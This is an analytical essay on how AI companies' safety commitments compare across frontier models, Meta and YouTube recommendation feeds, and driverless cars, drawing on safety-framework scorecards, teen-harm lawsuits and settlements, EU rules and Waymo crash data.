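Those zeros are hard to interpret because a company with excellent security may keep the details secret to avoid helping thieves, and it would get the same zero as a company with no security program. The figure also depends heavily on a single company's score. It is 17 percent in the team's summary but 23 percent in its detailed table, and whether Palantir gets full marks or none would account for the whole difference.

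The highest average, 92 percent, was for labeling AI-generated sound and pictures. Many companies earned points here only because they made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 percent. A company should not earn points for a question that does not apply to it.

The team also credited companies for any constructive step, even when their other actions contradicted it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although the researchers themselves think encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. This rule would be much too lenient for testing products, because a company could earn a yes on its feed by funding a helpline. Under the seven questions, a step that leaves the main risk in place earns "partly" at most.

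The other scorecard covers only what companies have written in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores them from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria, which cover how a company finds, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Firm promises score higher than statements about what a company "may" do.

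No company scored well. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A hypothetical company that copied its competitors' best passage on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from each other but would still fall far short of the benchmark.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework, scored by Stelling and colleagues |
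|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% |

OpenAI gets 83 percent on one scorecard and 33 on the other, mainly because the White House team gave credit for meeting a minimum and Stelling and colleagues measured the distance to an ideal. We can't tell from either score alone whether OpenAI is careful. A critic comparing products could easily score the frontier model by the lenient standard and the feed by the strict one, and the gap would then come from the scoring. To prevent this, a "yes" has to be equally hard to earn for both products.

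Rankings can also change depending on what a study measures. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google, but they note that AI Lab Watch, a website that also rates AI companies, gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The website considers a wider range of company behavior, while their study rewards explicit promises. They also disclose that SaferAI, where they did the work, helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 percent. That connection is a good reason to publish the evidence for each answer, as they did, though it doesn't make the score wrong.

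The same commitment can rate as strong or weak depending on the scale. METR's comparison lists Meta's commitment to halt as a plain yes. Stelling and colleagues gave it only 50 percent, still the highest score any company received on that criterion, objecting that Meta would stop only if a model "uniquely" enabled an attack. The seven questions allow only one answer between yes and no, so differences like this will be lost unless each answer comes with a sentence of explanation.

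A good framework also doesn't prove that the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual report on them. They still gave xAI credit for what it had written, because they were scoring documents.

Scores also go out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the scored version of its safety policy and removed its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Meta has since dropped the word "uniquely" from its own policy.

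Companies often leave readers to find such changes for themselves. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of frontier safety frameworks. Companies had published some explanation of eight of these revisions, but readers could not learn from those explanations what had changed and in which direction for 64 percent of the important changes. If a company gets credit for mentioning the general kind of promise affected, the figure falls to 30 percent. The lower figure is more reliable because the language models used to help check the coding disagreed mostly about whether an announcement was full or partial.

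Across all twelve revisions, three quarters of the important changes to existing promises weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, but anyone who scores a framework should name the version and check the framework again after each revision. Anyone who tests a product should do the same, since a feed can change much more often than a framework.

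### Choosing the products and reading silence

Choosing which products to test by looking for scandals makes it easy to get a damning result, especially for a company with many products. Suppose two companies are equally careful, and each of their products has an independent 10 percent chance of a scandal in a given year. A company with one product has a 10 percent chance of at least one scandal that year, while a company with 20 products has an 88 percent chance. A critic who searches the news for each company's worst product will find something on the larger company nearly every year, mostly because it has more products.

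It is better to choose products before looking at their records, for instance by taking those with the most users in each category. Products that have never been in court or that do better than the frontier model should stay on the list.

A "no" should rest on some evidence that the safeguard is missing, such as testimony, a regulator's finding or the company's own account. If outsiders can't tell whether the safeguard exists, the answer is "unknown" and the total becomes a range. For example, a feed with three yeses, two noes and two unknowns scores between 3 and 5 out of 7. The exception is public reporting, where the answer is "no" if the company has published nothing.

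The kind of evidence also differs between products. Lawsuits over social media have forced companies to hand over internal documents, but outsiders know frontier safety work mostly from what companies choose to publish. A comparison can therefore set private emails about a feed against a polished document about a model, which makes a company look worse on the feed even if it behaves the same way in both cases. To limit this bias, a scorer can compare written policies with written policies and known conduct with known conduct. Where nobody has seen how a company applies its frontier framework, a yes for that framework shows only that the written policy meets the standard.

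### Which company counts

California's law defines a company's affiliates broadly. In the text that AGORA reproduces, an "affiliate" is anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in revenue. The law firm Steptoe thinks that affiliates could include major investors (*California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*).

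A broad definition of "affiliate" makes sense for counting revenue, because otherwise a rich owner could avoid the rules by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But it is too broad for judging a company's conduct. Google and Waymo are affiliates, but Google's managers don't decide when Waymo's cars are safe enough. Steptoe's reading might also make Anthropic responsible for Amazon's face recognition, because Amazon is one of Anthropic's large investors.

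The test therefore scores the company that made the promise and the businesses it controls. A sister company's products get a separate score, which is evidence about the company that made the promise only if the same people made the decisions. If Elon Musk personally overruled safety staff at Tesla, that would be relevant to xAI, because he could do the same there. The acquisition date also matters, because someone else may have made the decisions that caused the harm before the company bought the product.

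Anthropic has almost no narrower products to test, so a comparison should mark it "not tested" for everything except its chatbot. Counting the lack of observed neglect as a good result would repeat the mistake of giving companies full marks for labeling images when they had made none. Anthropic has never had to choose between the safety of a feed and the advertising revenue the feed brings in.

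## Recommender systems at Meta and YouTube

Because of the lawsuits, outsiders know more about how Meta runs its feeds than about almost any other narrower AI product, but they know much less about YouTube.

### How a feed chooses the next post

Scoring every post for every user would take too long, so feeds work in stages. Meta's engineers described the stages for Instagram's Explore page in 2023. The software represents each user and each post as a list of numbers and retrieves the posts whose lists are closest to the user's. A small, fast model shortens the selection. A larger model then predicts the user's actions, and the software combines the weighted predictions, roughly:

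score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) − w₃ × P(see less)

P(see less) is the chance that the user will ask for fewer posts of that kind. Finally, the software filters out some posts and adds variety.

One way to build safety into the ranking score is to subtract points for predicted "see less" requests. Leaving clicks aside, suppose a post has a 10 percent chance of a like, weighted 1, and a 2 percent chance of a "see less" request, weighted 10. Its score is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, so it drops far down the feed.

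YouTube's engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin described a similar system in 2016. It cut millions of videos down to hundreds and ranked those by expected watch time, because ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles. A video with a 10 percent chance of being clicked and an average viewing time of two minutes per click has an expected watch time of 0.2 minutes. It ranks below a video with a 4 percent chance and an average of ten minutes, which has an expected watch time of 0.4 minutes. YouTube later added predictions of how satisfied viewers would say they were.

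These formulas use what people do or say in the app. A teenager's lost sleep has no effect on the score unless engineers find a measurable proxy for it.

Changing a single ranking weight can affect how much harmful content users see. From 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when ranking posts. Its researchers later found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. In September 2020, Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before, according to internal documents that the Washington Post described in 2021.

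### How a change reaches users

An engineer who wants to change a weight usually tests the change first on records of past behavior, then on a small random share of users while everyone else keeps the old version. After a week or more, the team compares the two groups on measures such as time spent and number of visits. If managers approve, the team extends the change in steps, often leaving a small group on the old version to catch slow effects, which can reverse the first result. Meta's analysts reported in 2022 that people who received far fewer notifications from Facebook used the app less at first but more after about a year.

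A safety limit could apply when managers decide whether to approve the change. An internal presentation from August 2022, "Late Night Use," reported behaviors associated with problematic use among 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram weekly, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). A test with 100,000 teenagers in each group would reliably detect a rise of about half a percentage point in a share that size. Meta could decide in advance not to launch any ranking change that caused such a rise. Unlike depression, late-night use is common enough to measure within weeks.

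Facebook did have a limit that could stop a launch, but its purpose was to prevent a drop in visits. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that Facebook had asked users which posts were "bad for the world", trained software to predict the answers, and demoted the posts that scored worst. People saw fewer such posts but opened the app less often. The team then weakened the demotion until visits no longer fell, and Facebook approved that version. Removing the weight on angry reactions had not reduced activity on Facebook, so this second case is better evidence of what the company would do when a safety change reduced use.

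### Meta's risk review

Meta has a separate company-wide risk review, which its frontier framework mentions. Part of the review is mandatory because a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which also cost the company $5 billion, requires Meta to assess the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. Meta's reviewers also considered other risks, including those to young people.

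In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system, which would list the risks and the requirements the team had to meet. The team itself would confirm that it had met them. Human reviewers would assess new kinds of risk and step in when a team requested human review. According to NPR, the plan covered important updates to Meta's algorithms, and Meta was also considering automated review for youth risk and AI safety.

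Meta responded that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The 90 percent figure was a plan, and it isn't publicly known how much Meta has automated. But in October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organization because automated checks had replaced some manual work.

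Automating risk review can be reasonable, since Meta runs far too many experiments for a committee to debate each one, and software may apply a rule more consistently than tired reviewers do. But the process depends on a product team recognizing its own risks. A small change to a ranking weight will look low-risk on a questionnaire even if thousands of such changes together keep teenagers up at night. Meta's frontier framework is stricter here because it requires staff to rate each model.

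### What Meta and Google knew

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Instagram research. According to one slide from 2019, the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on 11 of 12 problems, more of the girls who were struggling thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Meta was right that the slide didn't describe all girls. But both the slide and Meta's reply relied on what teenagers believed about the app's effect on them, which can differ from its actual effect.

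In 2020, Meta tested the effect more directly in a study called Project Mercury, working with the survey company Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using its apps. People who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to court filings that Reuters described in November 2025. Meta ended the project, and an employee warned that keeping quiet about the results would resemble the tobacco industry's conduct. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Such studies do have a known weakness, since participants know they have quit and may expect to feel better, but Meta could have run a better study if it wanted an answer.

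The New Mexico case, which the state brought over both child exploitation and mental health, produced evidence about software that recommends people. PPC Land lists several of the documents:

- In a June 2019 test, 26 percent of the accounts that Meta recommended to "groomers", meaning adults who approach children for sex, belonged to teenagers.
- In October 2020, staff wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of the connections between adults and minors that violated Meta's rules.
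- A May 2020 presentation connected fewer notifications with fewer sessions and less time spent.

Meta responded to some of this two years or more after the 2019 test. In 2021 it began making it harder for suspicious adults to find teenagers' accounts, and made new accounts private by default for users under 16. In September 2024 it introduced Teen Accounts, which have stricter default settings.

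Massachusetts also alleged in 2023 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had personally rejected a safeguard that staff widely supported, a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. According to the complaint, he justified the decision by saying that users wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing harm. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reported that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified in August 2026 that Meta had consistently put profit ahead of safety in designing its products. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record at the same trial.

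Far less of Google's internal research has become public. At the Los Angeles trial, YouTube argued that it is a video sharing and streaming service, not social media, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury found YouTube negligent, although it had turned off autoplay by default for users under 18 in 2021 and had begun limiting how often it recommended certain videos about body shape to teenagers in 2023.

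Plaintiffs' lawyers choose the most damaging documents, so the court record does not fairly represent what Meta's staff wrote. Relying on that record also puts companies that study harm at a disadvantage, because a company that never studied whether its feed hurt teenagers would have no findings to hand over. The stronger criticism of Meta is about what it decided after seeing the results of its research.

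### How strong the evidence of harm is

Most research measures the effects of social media as a whole, and only some bears on ranking. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. That is a small correlation, about 0.06, and it may not be causal. A 2023 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in *Nature* in 2024 that existing problems may often lead young people to use social media more or differently, rather than the reverse.

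Experiments can separate cause from effect, and they tend to find small harms. Before the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Either gain would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. However, the participants were adults, and the weeks before an election are unusual.

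Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) found a somewhat larger harm, about 0.085 standard deviations, when they compared American colleges that got Facebook early with those that got it later. Facebook reached those colleges between 2004 and 2006, before it had a ranked feed. If their result is right, social media can harm young people without any recommender system, perhaps by making it easy for them to compare themselves with others.

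Small average effects don't rule out serious harm. A feed could seriously harm one teenager in fifty and not harm the rest, and the average would barely change. Taking one person off Instagram also doesn't show what would happen if all their friends left too. Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist best known for arguing that phones and social media have damaged a generation, makes a similar point about effects on whole groups.

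The New Mexico court accepted much larger estimates. Zachary Ward, an expert witness, analyzed a state survey and estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. The share was 21 percent among children with any mental health concern, 26 percent for depression symptoms, and 15 percent for sleep deprivation. Meta's expert, Justin McCrary, criticized the analysis, but PPC Land reports that the judge found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete.

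Estimates like these are valid only if the link is causal. If half of all children are heavy users and have 1.53 times the risk of the others, the standard formula attributes about 21 percent of cases to heavy use. The formula would give the same 21 percent if anxiety led children to scroll more, but removing the feed would then prevent none of those cases. Researchers can adjust for other differences between children, but a survey taken at one point in time can't rule out this reverse causation.

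Ranking's effect on time spent is easier to show. In a 2023 study, Guess and colleagues switched some adult Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes barely changed. Overall, we have good evidence that personalized feeds keep people on the platforms longer, moderate evidence that social media slightly worsens the average user's mood, and weak evidence on how much of any harm to teenagers comes from the ranking itself.

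That uncertainty is only a partial defense for Meta. Companies test whether frontier models could help someone develop bioweapons without waiting for proof that a model has caused an attack. A company that applied the same caution to feeds would address late-night use before scientists agreed on whether feeds cause depression.

### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

The Los Angeles jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff, known in court as Kaley or KGM. Half of the $6 million was punitive damages. In June 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and YouTube joined Meta in appealing in July. According to ABC News, Meta argues that teenagers' mental health is too complicated to blame on one app. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

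New Mexico's case against Meta had two phases, dated in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In the first, from February 2 to March 24, a jury considered whether Meta had broken the state's law against unfair practices. It found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. In the second, in May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered whether Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with rights the whole community shares. On August 6 he ruled that they were and ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million over their effects, most of which will fund treatment.

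The judge cut the plan for that fund from 15 years to five and reduced the amount to reflect other platforms' share of the harm. He also ordered changes for users under 18 in New Mexico, including a limit of 90 hours a month across both apps, no notifications at night or during school hours, and hidden like counts. Meta has no deadline for making these changes and says it will appeal, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

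The judge refused to order any change to the recommendation algorithms. He wrote that the state's proposals were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" and would probably violate both the First Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. He did not restrict infinite scroll or autoplay either, although he accepted that they help make the apps highly rewarding for adolescents. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that he thought restricting only Meta could damage it unreasonably, because the whole industry uses these features, and that lawmakers or government agencies should decide. He also refused to appoint a child safety monitor, who would have had the power to choose what to measure and set acceptable levels.

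That monitor would have done something close to what companies agreed to do in paragraph II of the Seoul commitments, which is to set thresholds and check against them. The judge thought this went beyond a court's role. His complaint about vague proposals also suggests that a usable limit would need a number that both Meta and an outsider could check.

### The August settlement

The states' federal trial began in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Meta signed a settlement a week later, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it on August 26, the day the parties filed it. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, Texas reached a separate agreement worth more than $1 billion, which accounts for most of the difference between the states' figure of about $17 billion and Meta's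 $18 billion. Meta denies the allegations and any liability.

PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) totals the amounts in the agreement's exhibits at $12.2 billion guaranteed and $17.2 billion at most. Over ten years, the guaranteed amount averages $1.22 billion a year, about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

The two-hour limit covers Facebook and Instagram together, and only a parent can loosen it. It doesn't count messaging or videos of at least 22 minutes. Meta must also block most of both apps between midnight and 6 a.m., interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, and hide like counts. The agreement bans the cosmetic surgery filters that Zuckerberg had allegedly chosen to keep. Meta must respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours, according to the California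 Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

The agreement limits how often Meta's age checks may wrongly classify minors as adults. If Meta uses a commercial method, the limits are 3 percent of users aged 13 to 15 and 10 percent of those aged 16 and 17. The initial limits for Meta's own methods are looser. An independent auditor will examine Meta's compliance every year for five years, although most of the terms last for ten. The auditor will report to the attorneys general and publish summaries.

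Personalized ranking remains the default. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow, and Meta must remind them of the option every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off. Parents can require that feed and switch off autoplay. *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Fairplay, a child advocacy group, objected that the settlement does not turn recommendation algorithms off by default. The default seems to matter to Meta as well, since the study of chronological feeds found that people using them spent much less time on its apps.

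### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some of the limits will tighten only if other companies accept similar ones. The daily limit would then fall to one hour per app, and the overnight block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta (2026) names YouTube and TikTok as the rivals it wants to adopt the limits, but according to PPC Land, the agreement also requires Snap to accept them. Meta will hand over about $5 billion of the payment only if these companies accept the limits and large rivals make comparable payments.

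Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said that the framework "will only work if all our peers join us" because teenagers move between apps. Google similarly warns in its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its safeguards will protect society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection. A thief who can't steal Google's model can try to steal one from a less careful company, just as a teenager locked out of Instagram can switch to TikTok.

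The argument is weaker for feeds. If one developer lets a dangerous model escape, other developers' security may do little good. But a stricter limit at Meta alone would still do some good, because some teenagers who lose access to Instagram at 10 p.m. will go to sleep. Meta's concern about losing users to its rivals is understandable, but it is a commercial reason for a later cutoff. Its public appeal to those rivals also costs it little, because Meta would owe the rest only if they agreed to pay billions of dollars.

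### The free-speech objection

The plaintiffs avoided Section 230 by suing over design features such as autoplay rather than particular posts. Critics of the verdicts think this distinction fails because an endless scroll would not keep anyone awake if the posts were dull. They argue that the harm must therefore come partly from what people see, and that punishing the scroll means punishing a way of presenting speech. To avoid such verdicts, companies might also remove lawful material that helps some teenagers, such as discussion of depression or sexuality.

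Meta (2025) made its own free-speech argument when it sued in November 2025 to block California's restrictions on personalized feeds for minors. It said that billions of people use its services to share ideas and discuss subjects including politics and public health. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court majority had treated choosing and ordering posts according to a platform's own content standards as protected expression, but it left open whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior. On August 5, 2026, a federal judge in California found that algorithmic feeds served to minors are not protected speech.

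Meta agreed to the settlement's terms, so the court did not have to rule on the point. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some observers thought the states had won concessions that would not have survived constitutional scrutiny if a law or court had imposed them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the extra choices for families but warned that age checks would affect everyone's privacy and that the limits would apply to all children regardless of their needs.

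These are good reasons for courts to be careful about what they order, but they don't explain why a company would lack limits of its own. The First Amendment restrains governments, so Meta is free not to launch a ranking change that increases late-night use.

### What the EU requires

The EU's Digital Services Act covers ranking directly. A platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU can become a "very large online platform", and Facebook, Instagram and YouTube all have that status. At least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact, the company must assess the serious risks that the platform's design creates, including risks to minors and to mental well-being. The assessment must consider the recommender system. The company must also reduce the risks it finds, pay for a yearly independent audit, and publish reports on the assessment and the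 audit. It must offer at least one feed that doesn't use a profile of the user.

In October 2025, a Dutch court ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of a feed without profiling. A digital rights group had complained that the apps kept returning people who chose it to the personalized version.

The act has no equivalent of the Seoul thresholds. The company judges how serious each risk is, and the European Commission can challenge that judgment afterwards. It did so twice in 2026. On April 29 it issued preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram had failed to keep out children under 13. On July 10 it provisionally found that the two platforms' addictive design breached the act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender systems. Meta can contest both findings. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of its annual worldwide revenue,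 or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue.

Neither finding covers YouTube. In October 2024 the Commission asked YouTube for details of its recommender system, and a year later it asked for information about how YouTube protects minors. A request for information is not a finding of wrongdoing.

### The scores

The table applies the seven questions to the feeds that American teenagers see. The middle column scores the terms of the settlement, because Meta had until late December 2026 to make some of the changes and until February 2027 or later to make others.

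| Question | Meta's teen feed before August 2026 | Meta's teen feed under the settlement | YouTube's feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Partly, voluntary | Partly, voluntary | Partly, voluntary |
| Thresholds | No | Partly, compelled | Unknown |
| Safeguards tied to thresholds | No | Partly, compelled | Unknown |
| Condition for withholding | Partly, voluntary | Partly, voluntary | Unknown |
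| Responsibility and resources | Partly, voluntary | Partly, voluntary | Unknown |
| Public reporting | Partly, voluntary | Yes, compelled | Partly, voluntary |
| Outsiders | Partly, compelled | Yes, compelled | Partly, compelled |
| Total out of 7 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 to 5.5 |

Meta gets "partly" for risk assessment because it tested changes and studied harm but dropped Project Mercury and planned to automate most reviews. It also gets "partly" for withholding because its review process could hold back a product whose team had not met the review requirements. Meta had staff responsible for safety, but executives could overrule them. An expert witness in New Mexico said Meta's public reports measured how well it detected rule-breaking posts, not how much harm users suffered. Both companies get "partly" for outsiders because the EU's audits cover much of the same software but not its effects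 on Americans.

The "no" on thresholds is an inference. Meta measured problematic late-night use in 2022 but did not block overnight use by default until it settled four years later, and Béjar testified that time spent had taken priority over well-being. Meta could refute the inference by producing a written limit from that period. The settlement is rated only "partly" because it sets numbers for minutes of use, response times and errors in estimating age, but not for harm.

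YouTube reports the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos, but that figure doesn't measure how its ranking affects teenagers who watch permitted ones. YouTube's range is so wide that it could be doing much better or somewhat worse than Meta did before the settlement. The Los Angeles verdict counts against YouTube, but a finding of negligence doesn't establish which of these safeguards the company lacked.

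Meta's score rose by two points, entirely because of a settlement it signed a week into a trial. The earlier column is therefore a better guide to what Meta does voluntarily. Excluding the EU audits, which were compelled, Meta earned 2 of 6 points there. Under the settlement, Meta can still launch a ranking change without first showing that it does teenagers no harm, even if the change makes them use more of their two hours a day.

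## Driver assistance and driverless cars

US regulators have powers over cars that they lack over feeds. They can demand crash reports and force recalls, and California can keep a driverless car off the road until its maker has a permit. If companies are more careful with cars than with feeds, these powers may be part of the reason.

### Whose cars count

We count Amazon's Zoox taxis and NVIDIA's driving software as signatories' products because both companies signed the Seoul commitments. We score Waymo separately because it is Google's sister company.

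Tesla did not sign the commitments, but it has ties to xAI beyond Elon Musk and some shared money. Tesla has offered Grok in its cars since July 2025. It has also long shared executives and other resources with SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to The Business Times' *Elon Musk's next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026).

Tesla and SpaceX may soon merge. In October 2026, both boards set up special committees to explore a merger (Dow, 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders*). Musk argued that a merger would help the companies work together on chip design, robotics and software (Rao and Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*). By the end of November, the Wall Street Journal considered an all-stock deal possible before the new year (Pritchard, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger*). Holders of half of all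 Tesla shares would have to approve it.

### Who is driving

A scale from the standards body SAE International sorts driving systems into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the human may look away but must take over when asked. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within set limits, such as certain streets or weather, called its operational design domain. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could.

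Waymo and Zoox run Level 4 taxis. Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2, and so is the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), despite its name. California requires a permit for driverless cars but not for driver assistance, so Tesla can send customers a new version of Full Self-Driving without the state's approval, while Waymo needs approval before it expands into a new area.

### Safety cases, crash reports, recalls and permits

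A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim might be that a driverless taxi poses no unreasonable risk on the streets of Phoenix. The developer breaks this down into claims about individual hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. For each hazard, it sets an acceptance criterion, for example how often the car must avoid the collision in simulation, and supplies the test results. A reader can challenge the argument by finding a missing hazard, a lax criterion or a bad test.

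Waymo checks each new version of its software against such criteria before release, covering the vehicle's hardware, its driving and how the company runs the service. Google has adopted the same idea for frontier models, and since 2025 has promised a safety case review before it releases a model that reaches certain thresholds. Unlike Google, Waymo can also check its safety argument against millions of miles of real driving after release. Both companies write their own safety arguments and set most of the criteria themselves.

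The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required crash reports since 2021. Under the version of its order that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash if the driver-assistance or driverless system was on within the previous 30 seconds and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. Companies report less serious driverless crashes in a monthly report.

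California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Companies that signed the EU code have 10 days to report a death. These deadlines are similar to NHTSA's, but the rules differ more in what companies must report. SB 53 covers only a short list of incidents, such as a loss of control of a frontier model that injures someone, while NHTSA can require a report when a crash does no more than set off an airbag.

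A carmaker that finds a safety defect has five working days to tell NHTSA, and must fix the defect for free. If the company disputes the defect, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. For software, the fix is often an update that owners receive overnight. The closest equivalent in the Seoul commitments is paragraph IV, in which companies promise to withhold a dangerous model but decide for themselves when to do so.

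California also requires a permit before launch, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues only if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The company must apply again before it enlarges its service area, according to a letter about Waymo from the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026). Under rules approved in April 2026, a company must test each light vehicle system for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). Sierra Daily News reported that local officials can also order driverless cars out of an emergency zone.

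According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test self-driving cars with a driver and six have permits to test them without one. The state can also revoke permits. Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its driverless permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the DMV accused the company of misrepresenting the crash. General Motors gave up on Cruise's taxi service a year later.

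| Stage | Driverless cars | Driver assistance | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to launch | California permit, with new approval to expand | None | None under SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for others | Five days for serious crashes | 15 days in California, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Correction after release | NHTSA can order a recall | NHTSA can order a recall | No recall power in SB 53; the EU can order a withdrawal |

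Driverless cars face stricter rules than frontier models both before and after launch, while driver assistance does so only after launch, when people in and around the car have already been exposed to the risk.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that, over that distance, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, 82 percent fewer with any injury, and 82 percent fewer in which an airbag went off.

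Waymo's own researchers did the analysis. They took the company's crashes from its reports to NHTSA and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties. Since crash rates vary within a city, they gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They counted every crash in which a moving Waymo and another road user made contact, whoever was at fault.

Waymo had 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, which together with the percentage implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance could have changed such a small count. Three crashes would be plausible at the 95 percent level if the true average for that distance were anywhere between 0.6 and 8.8, so the real reduction could be as low as about 85 percent or as high as 99 percent. For crashes with any injury, there were about 182 against an expected 1,023, which gives a narrower range of about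 79 to 85 percent.

The injury comparison also depends on an adjustment for the many crashes that human drivers don't report to the police. Waymo's researchers assumed that 32 percent of crashes go unreported and raised the human injury rate to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be large, at about 74 percent. The researchers made no such adjustment for serious injuries.

Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to tell us much about deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, and at that rate there would be only about three deaths over the total distance Waymo has driven. The human drivers in the comparison also include drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

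Insurance claims offer a partial check on that last point. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, summarized in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles, and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. It compares types of crash and can't show how often they happen, but its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes agree in direction with Waymo's.

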